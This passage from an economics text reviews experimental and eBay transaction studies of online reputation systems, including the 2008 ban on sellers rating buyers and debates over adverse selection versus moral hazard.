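In Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, sellers decide only whether to ship after being paid. A buyer and a seller each start a round with 35 cents. The buyer can keep her money or send it to the seller for an item worth 50 cents to her. If he ships the item, which costs him 20 cents, they both end with 50 cents. If he keeps her money without shipping, he ends with 70 cents and she ends with nothing. A buyer therefore gains on average only if the seller ships more than 70% of the time. Every seller faces the same payoffs, so the rules create moral hazard but no differences in ability.

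The participants were 144 students at Pennsylvania State University, 48 in each of three markets. Each market ran for 30 rounds, and the students alternated between buying and selling. In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice, and buyers knew nothing about a seller's past. The feedback market paired people in the same way, but the computer showed the buyer every shipping decision the seller had made. In the partners market, the same two people traded in all 30 rounds. The computer generated the feedback, so it was always complete and true, unlike ratings on a real website.

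| Market | What the buyer could see | Share of opportunities in which she bought | Share when the seller had not yet sold anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Nothing | 37% | 65% |
| Feedback | The seller's past decisions, all with other buyers | 56% | 77% |
| Partners | The seller's past decisions, all with her | 83% | 93% |

Sellers in the strangers market shipped only about 36% of the time, so an average purchase returned 18 cents on the 35 the buyer spent. Buying declined round after round, and 16 of the 48 students finished with less than they would have had without any trade. In the feedback market, no student finished below that level, and the gains from trade were 2.8 times as large as in the strangers market. Gains in the partners market were 1.8 times those in the feedback market.

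Most of the improvement came from the sanctioning role, as the end of the game shows. Everyone knew that the market would close after round 30, and a seller in round 29 might be making his last sale. Trade in the feedback and partners markets held up well until the last two rounds and then collapsed. Sellers who were honest by nature would have kept shipping to the end, but those who shipped only for fear of losing customers had no reason to ship on their last sale. A few sellers did ship on what they knew was their last sale, so some of the honesty did not depend on the record.

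Students in the same session affect one another's behavior, so Bolton and colleagues counted each session as one observation, leaving only three per market. On that basis, the gain in completed trades was statistically significant, but the increase in buying from the strangers market to the feedback market was only marginally so (p = 0.08, one-sided).

### Identical payoffs, different sellers

In the feedback market, a seller's record strongly predicted whether he would ship. Buyers got back 40 cents on average from sellers who had shipped their last order and 17 cents from those who hadn't. Since an item is worth 50 cents if it arrives and nothing if it doesn't, these sellers must have shipped about 80% and 34% of the time, respectively.

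One explanation is that students differ in honesty, so a market designed to have only moral hazard may also have had adverse selection. Bolton and colleagues suggest a model in which some sellers always ship, some never do and the rest ship when it is in their interest. The other explanation is that a seller who has damaged his record has less reputation left to protect and so cheats again, much as sellers do after a bad rating in Dellarocas's model. The shipping rates fit both explanations.

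Buyers used the records, buying 65% of the time from sellers who had shipped their last order and 33% of the time from those who had not. They gave more weight to recent decisions. In the statistical model that Bolton and colleagues fitted, a failure to ship the latest order reduced buying about as much as five earlier failures. Buyers who believed that quality was fixed would give old and recent decisions equal weight, so these buyers behaved as if sellers could change.

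A very short record can be enough to discipline sellers. Bolton and colleagues cite an experiment by Keser in which traders who saw only each other's latest rating became significantly more trusting and more trustworthy. This agrees with Dellarocas's result that one visible rating can discipline a seller as well as thirty. However, Keser's traders did better for part of the game when they could see the whole history.

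### Why partners did better

Standard game theory predicts as much trade in the feedback market as in the partners market, because a seller should care only that some future buyer will know what he did, even if she isn't the buyer he cheated. The results contradict this, and Bolton and colleagues attribute the difference to benefits that spill over to other people.

When a buyer in the feedback market tries a seller with no record, only other buyers can use the information this creates. She also loses money on average, since buying from an untried seller returned 31 cents and keeping her money would have left her with 35. In the partners market, she can use the information herself in later rounds, and trying an untried partner returned 40 cents.

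Sellers' honesty has a similar side effect. When a seller in the feedback market had shipped his last order, buyers whose own last purchase had arrived bought from him at a rate 11 percentage points above the market average. For buyers whose last purchase had never arrived, the rate was only 2 points above average, although he had done nothing to them. Cheating therefore reduces other sellers' trade, and honesty earns goodwill that other sellers share. In a partnership, all of the benefit or harm goes to the seller who caused it.

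Bolton and colleagues suggest that marketplaces publish how often sellers across the market deliver, so that a buyer whose seller once failed to deliver can see that her experience was unusual. This would help only where most sellers deliver.

### Taking the threat away

If people behave well only because they fear a penalty, they may behave worse than before once the penalty disappears. Earlier research had found this effect with contracts and fines. Kuwabara tested whether reputation systems cause it too.

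In one experiment, 83 students sold ten hours of service per round to simulated clients. An hour of good work earned the student 1 point and an hour of poor work earned 3. One group worked without any enforcement. A second group worked under contracts that nearly always fined them for poor work. A third group served a single client, who was more likely to skip the next round after receiving more poor work. The fourth group received ratings, and new clients refused a student 65% of the time after a bad rating but 5% after a good one. After 20 rounds, everyone did three more rounds with no enforcement.

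During the 20 rounds, all three kinds of enforcement produced more good work than no enforcement did, with contracts producing the most and ratings the least. Good work fell sharply in all three groups when enforcement ended. The contract group fell slightly below the students who had never faced enforcement, the single-client group fell to their level, and the rated group stayed above them. The rated group's lead depends on the comparison used, because rated students did no better than the unenforced students had done in their own first three rounds. Kuwabara therefore concludes only that honesty falls less after ratings than after contracts or repeated dealings.

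Bad ratings posed little financial threat to the rated students. A student lost a round's income only if three clients refused him, which would happen about 27% of the time after a bad rating if the refusals were independent (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). A student who always did poor work would then average about 22 points per round, more than twice the 10 he could earn from good work. Students did not know the odds of getting a good rating, so they may have overestimated the danger, or they may have cared about the ratings for their own sake. Either way, they did not behave like the seller in the theory, who weighs the cost of effort against lost profits.

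In a companion experiment, 101 students hired simulated agents for up to ten hours per round, and the design fixed quality so that every agent always did good work. Ratings therefore could not discipline the agents and could affect only what the students believed. One agent had a score of 91% positive instead of the usual 95 to 100%, and students hired him for noticeably fewer hours, although he worked as well as the others.

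After eight rounds, the students moved to a market with no enforcement. Those who had used ratings bought about 1.6 more hours per round than those who had never had any enforcement, and those who had used contracts bought the fewest. Every group had received perfect service in the first eight rounds, so the difference came from how the students explained that service. Kuwabara argues that contracts give people a reason to credit the contract for good service, whereas ratings leave enough risk that people can credit one another.

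He repeated both experiments at a different university five years later, using a contract weak enough that it produced no more trust or good work than ratings did. Ratings still left people more trusting and more honest afterwards. He also recruited 475 eBay users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had some of them recall their own feedback scores before playing a trust game. Those who recalled their scores first were more trusting and more trustworthy than those who played first.

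These findings apply to reputation systems that work well, because Kuwabara's simulated agents never cheated anyone. A buyer who had lost money to a seller with a 100% score might draw a different conclusion.

### The same seller under two names

Sellers with better records often get higher prices on eBay, but they may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or have better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed most of these differences by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 matched pairs of lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards of similar value. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his established name and sold the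 other under a new one. He gave every buyer the same service.

The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. In the 139 pairs that gave usable evidence of buyers' preference, the established name did better 81 times. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for the same kind of lot from the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical sale of $15. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from just below zero to nearly 19%.

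Some of this premium may not have come from the public score. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had previously rated Swanson placed 24% of the bids on lots listed under his established name, but only 11% of the bids on lots listed under the new names. They knew from their own dealings that he was reliable, as a buyer in the partners market would.

The seller was the same throughout, so the premium shows that buyers respond to a seller's record. It does not show whether the record informs buyers or disciplines sellers, because both depend on that response. Resnick and colleagues say their data can't separate the two.

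How strongly the premium would deter cheating depends on how many buyers Swanson could cheat before losing it, which the experiment did not measure. If he took $15 for a lot and never sent it, losing the whole premium would cost him more than that within about 13 further sales, and he listed dozens of items a week. But one more complaint would hardly affect a score above 2,000.

A second experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and gave each account one or two negative ratings, complaining that the item was in worse condition than described or did not match its description. The dealer then listed 35 more matched pairs, with one lot in each pair under an account with complaints and the other under an account without. The accounts without complaints sold 46% of their lots and those with complaints sold 40%, a difference that could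 easily be due to chance in so small a sample. When buyers showed a preference within a pair, they favored the account with complaints 11 times and the other 9 times.

Buyers had good reason to care about the complaints. In eBay transactions from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no neutral or negative ones got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier neutral or negative rating. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers never saw the complaints. Next to each listing, eBay then showed only the seller's positive ratings minus negative ones, and buyers had to click through to see more. The fake complaints were also vague and came from accounts with no history, so buyers who did see them may have ignored them.

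### Checking ratings against the goods

A price premium reflects what buyers believe about a seller, but not whether those beliefs are correct. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, bought goods from eBay sellers and had experts examine them. They chose baseball cards because professional graders score a card's condition from 1 to 10, and a small difference in grade can greatly change its value. In July 2001, the low end of the price range for a 1989 Ken Griffey Jr. card was $60 at grade 8 and $1,200 at grade 10.

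Many sellers described their ungraded cards as a 9 or a 10. These claims were implausible, since grading cost at most $20 and a seller who had a 10 would have paid for it. Jin and Kato followed 1,124 auctions of five well-known cards and found that, among ungraded cards, a claim of 9 still raised the price by about 33% and a claim of 10 by about 51%, compared with claims below 9.

They then paid for 107 ungraded cards, about half from sellers who made high claims and half from sellers who made modest claims or none. About one purchase in ten never arrived or turned out to be counterfeit, and this happened more often with the sellers who made high claims. The genuine cards those sellers sent were no better than anyone else's.

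Sellers with higher eBay scores were less likely to make bold claims, fail to deliver or send counterfeits. But among the genuine cards that arrived, a seller's score was unrelated to the card's grade. Jin and Kato attribute this partly to the fact that most feedback is about whether the transaction went smoothly, and a user can build up a score by buying cheap items of any kind.

Jin and Kato did not change any seller's record, so they can't tell whether sellers with high scores were honest by nature or were protecting those scores. The scores failed to discipline at least two of the sellers they dealt with, who built up good ratings, then stopped delivering, collected more than 20 complaints and abandoned their accounts. A seller who cared only about the current auction would do better to exaggerate a card's grade. Doubling a seller's score made a sale about 3.3% more likely and did not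 raise the price, whereas claiming one extra grade for an ungraded card made a sale about 4.6% more likely and raised the price by about 22%.

### Giving newcomers a record

The closest test of reputation as pure information comes from the labor market. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, invited data-entry workers on oDesk, a website for remote freelance work, to apply for ten-hour jobs. She hired 952 workers at random from the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less. About three quarters of those hired had never had a job on the site. The other 2,815 applicants were the control group. Because of the random choice, the two groups were equally able on average, and any later difference between them came from the job and the record it left.

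She rated the workers' speed, accuracy, punctuality and attention to instructions on the site's scale of one to five, and divided the 952 workers at random into two equal groups. Workers in one group got at most a bland comment of the kind usual on oDesk, saying that they had been a pleasure to work with. In the other group, workers with ratings of at least four also got a detailed comment comparing their speed and accuracy with those of the other people she had hired. The ethics board did not allow detailed comments about workers with lower ratings, who made up about 17% of those rated.

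Over the next two months, inexperienced workers in the group with bland comments earned about three times as much as similar workers in the control group. They were also more likely to find work and asked for higher wages. Detailed comments raised average earnings further, but only because they helped workers who had done well more than they hurt those who had done poorly.

Pallais considered explanations for these gains other than information. Workers with detailed comments had done the same job as those with bland ones, so skills learned on the job cannot explain the difference between them. Workers' prospects did not improve until their evaluations became public, which suggests that employers were not simply impressed that someone had hired them. Adding a sentence about how many people the employer had hired made no difference, so detailed comments probably did not help by suggesting a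 large, competent employer. The promise of a detailed comment could not have made anyone work harder, because workers did not know about it until it appeared.

Sanctioning may still have contributed. A worker with a good rating has more to lose than one with no rating, so later employers may have hired the rated workers partly because they expected them to be careful. But this can't easily explain why detailed comments hurt the weaker workers, who all had ratings of four or five to protect.

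The experiment also shows how severe the cold-start problem can be. Only 4% of the inexperienced workers in the control group found any job while the treatment group was working for Pallais. An employer who tries a novice has to spend time explaining the job and risks getting poor work, but the rating is public, so the worker and other employers get most of the benefit. Buyers who tried untested sellers in the feedback market were in the same position. Across oDesk's 74 job categories, employment rose and wages fell in those where Pallais had hired more people, relative to the other categories. She estimates that the gains to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment, even though the data the workers entered was useless.

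### Sending buyers to better sellers

A marketplace can also act on ratings without showing them to buyers. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) tested this on eBay with a score that divided a seller's positive ratings by the seller's total number of transactions, so a transaction with no rating lowered the score. Buyers could not calculate it because eBay did not publish the number of transactions. Dellarocas had found that the opposite rule, treating a missing rating as a positive one, was best for disciplining sellers.

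eBay changed its search results for a random sample of buyers to favor sellers with higher scores. These buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than buyers who saw the usual results. Both groups were shopping on the site at the same time, so a general improvement in sellers' effort can't explain the difference. The new results helped buyers by directing them to better sellers, which is the expected benefit of reputation's signalling role.

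Nosko and Tadelis recommend keeping a score secret if it counts buyers' silence against sellers, because sellers who knew this might pester silent buyers for praise. But sellers can't respond to a score they don't know about, so a secret score can steer buyers without disciplining sellers.

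## Transaction data: the eBay rule change of May 2008

In May 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative or neutral ratings for their buyers. Many sellers had used such ratings to punish buyers who complained, so the new rule made it safer to complain. Buyers' experiences then improved, and two teams of economists studied why. One concluded that sellers had begun to treat buyers better, while the other concluded that most of the improvement came from bad sellers losing business.

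### Retaliation before the change

Until May 2008, each side of an eBay sale could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared, so a seller could answer a bad rating with one of his own. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) measured how often this happened in the electronics category. When the buyer rated first and left a negative or neutral rating, the seller responded with a negative or neutral rating 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% when the buyer's rating was positive.

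Most of the 37% was probably retaliation, because sellers who rated first gave a negative or neutral rating to only 8% of the buyers who later gave them one. Some of the 37% may have reflected a real grievance, since a sale that goes badly can annoy both sides.

Buyers had reasons to fear a bad rating. Some also sold on eBay, where listing pages combined the ratings a user had received as a buyer and as a seller. Sellers could turn away buyers with poor scores, and a user with many negative ratings could expect less sympathy from eBay in a dispute.

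Retaliation could also erase the original complaint, because eBay would withdraw both ratings if both parties agreed. Ye (2013), in *Reciprocity in Online Markets*, compared 198 sellers who had retaliated and then obtained such a withdrawal in the summer of 2007 with 198 similar sellers who had not. The two groups' visible ratings were almost the same, at 99.4% and 99.6% positive. When Ye included the withdrawn ratings, 1.49% of the retaliators' ratings were negative, compared with 0.47% for the others.

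Sellers who used this tactic resisted the new rule. After eBay announced it in January 2008, some sellers organized a week-long strike. Ye identified 398 sellers who had pledged to join. Complaints that they had retaliated against and then got buyers to withdraw were nearly eight times as common in their feedback as in that of ordinary sellers.

The new rule ended retaliation, and eBay abolished withdrawal of feedback by mutual agreement at the same time. A more honest record should both inform buyers and discipline sellers. In principle, transaction data can separate these effects by showing how much trade moved to better sellers and how much individual sellers improved.

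### The same sellers before and after

In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) followed 14,937 eBay users who had offered something for sale in May 2007 in one of five categories, including laptops, trading cards and model trains. They downloaded each user's public record 18 times between June 2007 and July 2009.

The study judges sellers by their detailed seller ratings, which eBay had introduced in May 2007, because the new rule changed what buyers dared to say in ordinary ratings. Buyers could give a seller one to five stars for accuracy of description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay displayed only the average over the previous 12 months, and only for sellers with at least ten such ratings, so sellers could not tell who had marked them down. Buyers could therefore be frank in detailed ratings both before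 and after May 2008. Over the whole period, 5,224 sellers had enough of these ratings to study.

A 12-month average hides sudden changes. Suppose a seller gets the same number of ratings every month, and they average 4.70 stars before the rule change and 4.76 after it. His displayed score will be 4.715 after three months and 4.73 after six, and it will reach 4.76 only after a year. At any point in that year,

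displayed score = old average + improvement × share of the past year's ratings received since the change

Klein and colleagues knew each seller's displayed score and could calculate the share from the number of ratings he received each month. This let them estimate the improvement as how much the score rose as the share went from zero to one. In the example, the score rises by 0.015 while the share rises by 0.25, so the improvement is 0.015/0.25 = 0.06. They compared each seller only with himself, so the departure of bad sellers could not raise the estimate.

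The average seller's ratings rose by 0.058 from 4.71, as if about six buyers in every hundred had given one more star. Because sellers' scores were so close together, this was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Ratings rose by 0.090 for sellers who had been below the median score of 4.75, and by 0.032 for the rest.

Low-rated sellers' scores might have risen anyway if they were low partly because of bad luck. To check this, Klein and colleagues sorted sellers by their scores in August 2007 instead, and the low group's scores still rose only after the rule change. The five-star limit explains part of the difference in improvement between the groups, since the better sellers had less room to improve. The lower-rated sellers closed about 22% of their distance from five stars and the others about 17%, a much smaller difference than in the raw gains.

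The true improvement may have been larger than these figures indicate. A buyer could leave a detailed rating only if she also left an ordinary one, so a buyer who stayed silent for fear of retaliation left neither. If some unhappy buyers began to rate sellers after May 2008, their ratings would have lowered the scores.

Klein and colleagues then examined how many sellers left the market, meaning that they stopped receiving ordinary ratings. About 1.2% of sellers left each month before the change, and the rate afterwards was only 0.04 percentage points higher. Lower-rated sellers left more often, at about 1.8% a month, but their rate did not rise noticeably either. In the earlier working paper, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013) found that the worst-rated tenth of sellers left, if anything, less often after the change.

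They concluded that the rule had reduced moral hazard but not adverse selection. Their explanation is that bad sellers lost less by improving than by leaving. In a sample of 470 negative comments from before the change, 43% were about communication, 38% about items that never arrived, 18% about items in poor condition, and 12% about slow shipping. A seller can answer messages and post parcels promptly with little effort.

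Klein and colleagues did not detect a rise in seller exit, but their data cannot rule out a substantial one. The margin of error around their estimate runs from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points a month to a rise of about 0.4, and a rise of 0.4 would mean a third more departures.

### Every sale in one category

Hui and colleagues had data on all electronics sales on eBay from July 2007 to July 2009, including disputes that buyers took to eBay. After the change, the share of negative ratings fell by 50%, the share of detailed ratings with one or two stars by 19%, and the number of disputes by 17%.

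The fall in negative ratings is surprising because buyers had just become free to leave them, and the other data sets do not match it. Among the users Klein and colleagues classed mainly as sellers, the share of positive ratings dropped by 2.7 percentage points right after the change and then gradually recovered. Ye also found that negative ratings became more common. Buyers in the electronics category also rated fewer of their purchases, 62% after the change compared with 68% before, perhaps because sellers had stopped pressing them for praise. Disputes depend less on rating habits, so the 17% fall in disputes is probably the best guide to how much buyers' experiences improved.

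Hui and colleagues also report that buyers became 5 percentage points less likely to stop buying on eBay for six months. But when they left out the months between the announcement and the change, the same calculation showed buyers becoming 14.5 points more likely to stop. The improvement reappeared only when they compared each buyer with herself.

Their case for selection begins with sellers who retaliated. Each act of retaliation in one half-year was associated with 18 fewer sales in the next half-year before the change, and more than 70 fewer after it. These losses must come mostly from large sellers, since the average seller sold only 30 items in six months. Sellers also became more likely to leave the market, but the size of the rise is very uncertain. The estimate is 1.6 percentage points under one definition of leaving and 16.5 under another, though the definitions differ only in whether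 a seller must be inactive for three months or six.

### Splitting the improvement in two

The overall share of bad sales depends on how much each seller sells and how often those sales go wrong. To divide the improvement between selection and effort, Hui and colleagues attribute changes in how much each seller sells to adverse selection and changes in how often each seller's sales go wrong to moral hazard.

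To take an invented example, a good seller improves and gains customers, while a bad seller improves slightly and loses half his customers.

| | Sales before | Bad sales before | Sales after | Bad sales after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 100 | 2 (2%) | 120 | 1.2 (1%) |
| Seller B | 100 | 10 (10%) | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Total | 200 | 12 (6%) | 170 | 5.2 (3.1%) |

There are 6.8 fewer bad sales after the change. If the sellers' sales had changed but neither had improved, there would have been 7.4 bad sales, 4.6 fewer than before, so selection accounts for 4.6/6.8, or 68%, of the fall. One could equally start with the improvement in service. If both sellers had improved but still made 100 sales each, there would have been nine bad sales, three fewer than before. This leaves 3.8 for selection, or 56%.

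The two answers differ mainly because of the 50 sales that B no longer makes. Five of them would have gone wrong at his old failure rate and four at his new one. Either B's improvement or the loss of those customers would have prevented the fifth failure, so there is no correct way to assign it to one or the other.

The example also exaggerates selection because the sellers together make 30 fewer sales, which reduces the number of bad sales even if the average buyer is no better off. Hui and colleagues avoid this problem by using each seller's share of the market. In the example, the proportion of bad sales falls from 6% to 3.1%, and customers moving from B to A account for 56% or 49% of that fall.

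They applied the method to the three months before and the three months after the change. The table shows how much of the improvement they attribute to selection.

| Measure of bad sales | Selection, using sellers' old failure rates | Selection, using sellers' new failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed ratings of one or two stars | 77% | 75% |
| Negative or neutral ratings | 49% | 60% |
| Complaints of any kind | 60% | 70% |

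This is the source of their headline estimate that selection explains 49–77% of the improvement. For negative ratings and complaints, selection explains more when they use the new failure rates, the opposite of the example, so sellers who gained market share improved more than sellers who lost it. Some sellers who were losing customers may have stopped trying, as sellers with damaged records do in Dellarocas's model.

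The range of 49–77% also understates the uncertainty. When Hui and colleagues compared single months, or used each seller's earlier record to predict what that seller would have done without the rule, the figure for selection ranged from 42% to 97%. They suggest that selection matters more in the first month because buyers can switch sellers at once, while sellers take longer to improve. The estimates based on these predictions fit that explanation for detailed ratings and negative ratings, but for complaints selection mattered more over three months than over one.

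### What else changed that spring

The ban on negative ratings of buyers was part of a larger package. According to ABC News' *EBay Plans Lower Fees, Tighter Seller Standards* (2008), eBay also planned to give sellers with low buyer satisfaction less exposure in search results. PowerSellers, the high-volume sellers in eBay's rewards program, would get 5% off some fees if all four of their detailed ratings were at least 4.6, and 15% off if all four were at least 4.8. From July, a seller would need a score of at least 4.5 to qualify as a PowerSeller.

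These measures could have produced both teams' results without the ban. The discount gave sellers a new reason to earn more stars, even if buyers had never feared retaliation. Sellers whom eBay moved down the search results would lose sales even if buyers learned nothing new about them.

Klein and colleagues concluded that the search results, the discounts, the economy and a shift from auctions to fixed prices were all unlikely to have caused the rise in detailed ratings. Their best evidence is that scores were almost flat before May 2008 and began to rise immediately afterwards. But most of the rise came between mid-May and October, which includes the start of the July requirement.

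A change in which ratings eBay kept may also have raised scores. eBay announced on its Indian site (*Upcoming Changes to Feedback*, 2008) that from May it would delete negative and neutral ratings left by suspended buyers, along with the detailed ratings that went with them. This would raise sellers' averages even if nobody's service improved, though probably not by much, since few buyers get suspended.

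Neither team had a comparison group, because eBay imposed the rule on everyone at once. Klein and colleagues say the ideal comparison would be a similar market without the change, but none exists. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that other changes on eBay or in the wider economy affected their results.

### Seasoned sellers and shrinking sellers

Hui and colleagues give two reasons why Klein and colleagues found no effect on selection. One is the sample, which Klein and colleagues chose a year before the rule change, so any seller still active in May 2008 had already lasted at least a year and was less likely to leave than a newcomer. The sample also has no sellers who joined eBay during that year, and the analysis leaves out sellers with too few detailed ratings.

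Hui and colleagues found that sellers with fewer than 12 sales a year received more negative ratings for several months after the change, while larger sellers received fewer. The small sellers' ratings began to recover after about six months, perhaps because better sellers had replaced the bad ones. Klein and colleagues' sample could not show such turnover, but it covers the kind of seller who makes most of the sales on eBay, so its results still apply to most buyers.

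When Hui and colleagues applied their own method to Klein and colleagues' data, they attributed 48–58% of the improvement to selection, though they do not show the calculation. If this is right, most of the disagreement comes from the method and only a small part from the sample.

Hui and colleagues also object that a seller can lose most of his business without leaving. Many people who stop selling professionally on eBay still come back to sell an old phone, so a test for exit would count them as active. They therefore treat any loss of market share by a bad seller as a reduction in adverse selection.

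Klein and colleagues had also tested for lost business, which Hui and colleagues do not mention. They counted the detailed ratings each seller received per month and found no drop at the time of the rule change. But this count was also an average over the past year, so it could fall only gradually even if a seller lost half their customers overnight. Lost business would therefore show up in the trend after the change.

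In their results, lower-rated sellers did lose business after the change. These sellers received about 39 detailed ratings a month, a number that was roughly steady before the change and then fell by about 0.6 each month. The number for higher-rated sellers had been growing by about 0.7 each month and then leveled off. Both groups therefore slowed by similar amounts, which looks more like a general slump than a response to the new rule. Higher-rated sellers gained on lower-rated ones after May 2008, but no faster than before.

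Earlier trends could affect the 48–58% figure. In its simple form, the method of Hui and colleagues assumes that every seller would have kept the same market share without the rule, so if trade was already moving towards better sellers, the method would attribute that movement to the rule. In their own electronics data, Hui and colleagues allowed for earlier trends by predicting each seller's sales and quality, and selection then appeared even more important. They do not report doing the same with the other team's data.

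The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Klein and colleagues compared each seller before and after the rule change and showed that individual sellers improved, but this method cannot measure how much buyers gained by switching sellers. Hui and colleagues also found that almost every group of sellers improved, and their main estimates attribute 23–51% of the gain to effort. The evidence that sellers tried harder is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rule drove bad sellers out.

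### Found out or punished

Even a perfect measurement of which sellers lost sales would not show why they lost them. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that when an eBay seller gets his first negative rating, his weekly sales go from growing by 7% to shrinking by 7%. Buyers may have learned that he is a bad seller, or they may be punishing him even though they think no worse of him.

Hui and colleagues count a seller's lost sales as a reduction in adverse selection whether his poor service is lasting or temporary. Their method would therefore find selection even in a market of identical sellers. To conclude that a seller had been identified as low quality, one would need to know that his poor service was lasting.

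Klein and colleagues estimate that 40–50% of the variation in sellers' monthly ratings comes from stable differences between sellers. Sellers with low scores improved after the rule change but still scored lower than the others. This is some evidence that buyers were right to avoid low-scoring sellers, whether or not they also meant to punish them.

Sellers can differ in stable ways without differing in ability, however. In Klein and colleagues' model, bad sellers find effort harder, so they can give good service but need a stronger reason to do so. In Hui and colleagues' model, only high-quality sellers can improve through effort, so low-quality sellers can only lose business. The large improvement among lower-rated sellers fits Klein and colleagues' model better. Under that model, the same rating can both inform buyers about a seller and give him a reason to improve.

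Between the summers of 2007 and 2008, the share of negative ratings rose from 1.49% to 1.54% for Ye's retaliators and from 0.47% to 0.87% for similar sellers who had not retaliated. The rule change let buyers complain more freely about both groups, so Ye attributes the smaller rise among the retaliators to extra effort by those sellers.

Chance could explain some of this difference. Ye picked the retaliators partly because they had received negative ratings in the summer of 2007, so some probably had an unusually bad summer and would have done better the next year anyway. To test the role of retaliation, Ye also studied 98 sellers who had not retaliated but had persuaded buyers to withdraw negative ratings, often by apologizing or offering a refund. Chance should have affected these sellers in the same way, but they did not improve relative to similar sellers. This supports Ye's explanation,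 although the group is small.

The change also let buyers see that the retaliators were worse than the similar sellers, even though the retaliators were apparently trying harder. Before the change, the two groups' visible records looked equally good. Afterwards, the retaliators had nearly twice the share of negative ratings. Ye concludes that a model with both hidden quality and hidden effort is probably closer to reality than a model with only one of them.

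## Transaction data: what a record is worth and what ratings leave out

The two teams that studied eBay's May 2008 rule change could compare the site before and after it. Other economists have tried to estimate the value of reputation from ordinary sales data, and their estimates depend on whether they assume sellers can choose how well to serve buyers.

### A market without badges

*Reputation and adverse selection* (Saeedi 2019) assumes that sellers cannot control their quality. In the model, each seller has a lasting quality that buyers cannot see, plus random monthly variation. Saeedi applied the model to 769 eBay sellers of iPods in 2008 and 2009.

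She measured reputation by two marks that buyers saw: the Powerseller badge, which eBay gave to high-volume sellers with good ratings, and registered eBay store status, for which sellers paid a monthly fee. Powersellers got about 3% more for new iPods, and stores about 4% more. She did not use the share of positive ratings, because it was close to 100% for nearly every seller and had no significant correlation with prices.

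The harder task was to estimate each seller's hidden quality. Saeedi's 2012 draft, *Reputation and Adverse Selection*, sets out the method in full. Sellers in the model choose how many iPods to auction, and a seller who doubles his sales lowers his own price by about $2.80. If he cared only about this month's profit, he would stop once his margin fell to about $4 per iPod. But the badge requires large sales for three months running as well as good service, so a good seller has a reason to sell more than that. A poor seller has less reason to, because he would probably fail the service requirement anyway. Saeedi proves that, in this model, the better of two sellers in the same position never sells less. After allowing for badges and recent sales, she could therefore treat a seller's tendency to sell more as a sign of higher quality.

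She estimated costs by assuming that sellers had made the most profitable choices open to them, then simulating what each would have earned by selling somewhat more or less. If her guess at the cost of obtaining an iPod was too low, sellers would appear to be passing up easy profits, and if it was too high, they would appear to be selling at a loss. Their apparent mistakes were smallest at a cost of about $129. The same method put the monthly cost of a store at about $40, within the range of eBay's actual fees.

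Saeedi then simulated the market without badges or stores. Buyers can no longer tell sellers apart, so good sellers lose their higher prices and their reason to sell more. Their market share falls, average quality falls with it, and prices fall further. Sellers' total profit drops by 66%, eBay's profit by 38%, and consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 35%. The losses are large even though badges raised prices by only 3 or 4%, partly because margins are thin. On a $135 iPod, 3% is about $4, as much as the whole margin in the draft's estimates.

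Such figures depend on how the economist builds the model. The 2012 draft put the losses at 73% for sellers, 84% for eBay and 60% for buyers.

The simulation also cannot measure any effect of reputation on effort, because it assumes that each seller's service stays the same when the badges disappear. Real sellers with no badge to lose might pack carelessly or describe a scratched iPod as new, and buyers would then lose more than 35%. But some of what the model treats as fixed quality may be effort that the badge encouraged. Sellers would then differ less by nature than the estimates suggest, and telling them apart would be worth less. Nobody inspected the iPods, and the draft assumes that all sellers pay the same for their stock, so a mediocre seller with a cheap supplier would look like a good one. Saeedi names seller-chosen quality as an important extension and suggests using buyers' disputes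 to measure how often sellers with different reputations give poor service.

### Refunds instead of reputation

In September 2010, eBay introduced a buyer protection program that refunds buyers when an item does not arrive or does not match its description. If the seller bears the cost, a refund can serve both purposes of reputation, informing buyers and disciplining sellers.

In the running example, a good experience is worth $100, and H and L sellers satisfy 85% and 45% of their buyers. If every disappointed buyer gets a refund, a buyer can safely pay any seller $100. After refunds, an H seller keeps an average of $85 per sale and an L seller $45, the same as they would get from buyers who knew their types. An L seller with costs of $52 therefore leaves at once, even though no buyer has read a rating.

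Refunds would also give the gutter cleaner a reason to work. A client who gets a refund whenever her gutters overflow will pay him up to 1.18 for a proper cleaning. If he skips the job, he saves 0.40 but pays an average of 0.47 more in refunds, so he cleans properly even if he never expects another job. He makes the ideal profit of 0.60 because a refund, unlike a ban, goes to a client who pays more in advance for it. The weakness is that a client whose gutters did not overflow can also ask for her money back.

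*Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, 2016) measured what happened when eBay added buyer protection to its badges. The price premium for a badge shrank, as the example would suggest. Sellers' quality rose, which the study counts as reduced moral hazard, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, which it counts as reduced adverse selection. Total welfare rose by an estimated 2.9%. This gain is much smaller than the losses in Saeedi's simulation, but she removed every sign of reputation from a market, while eBay added a guarantee to one that already had reputations.

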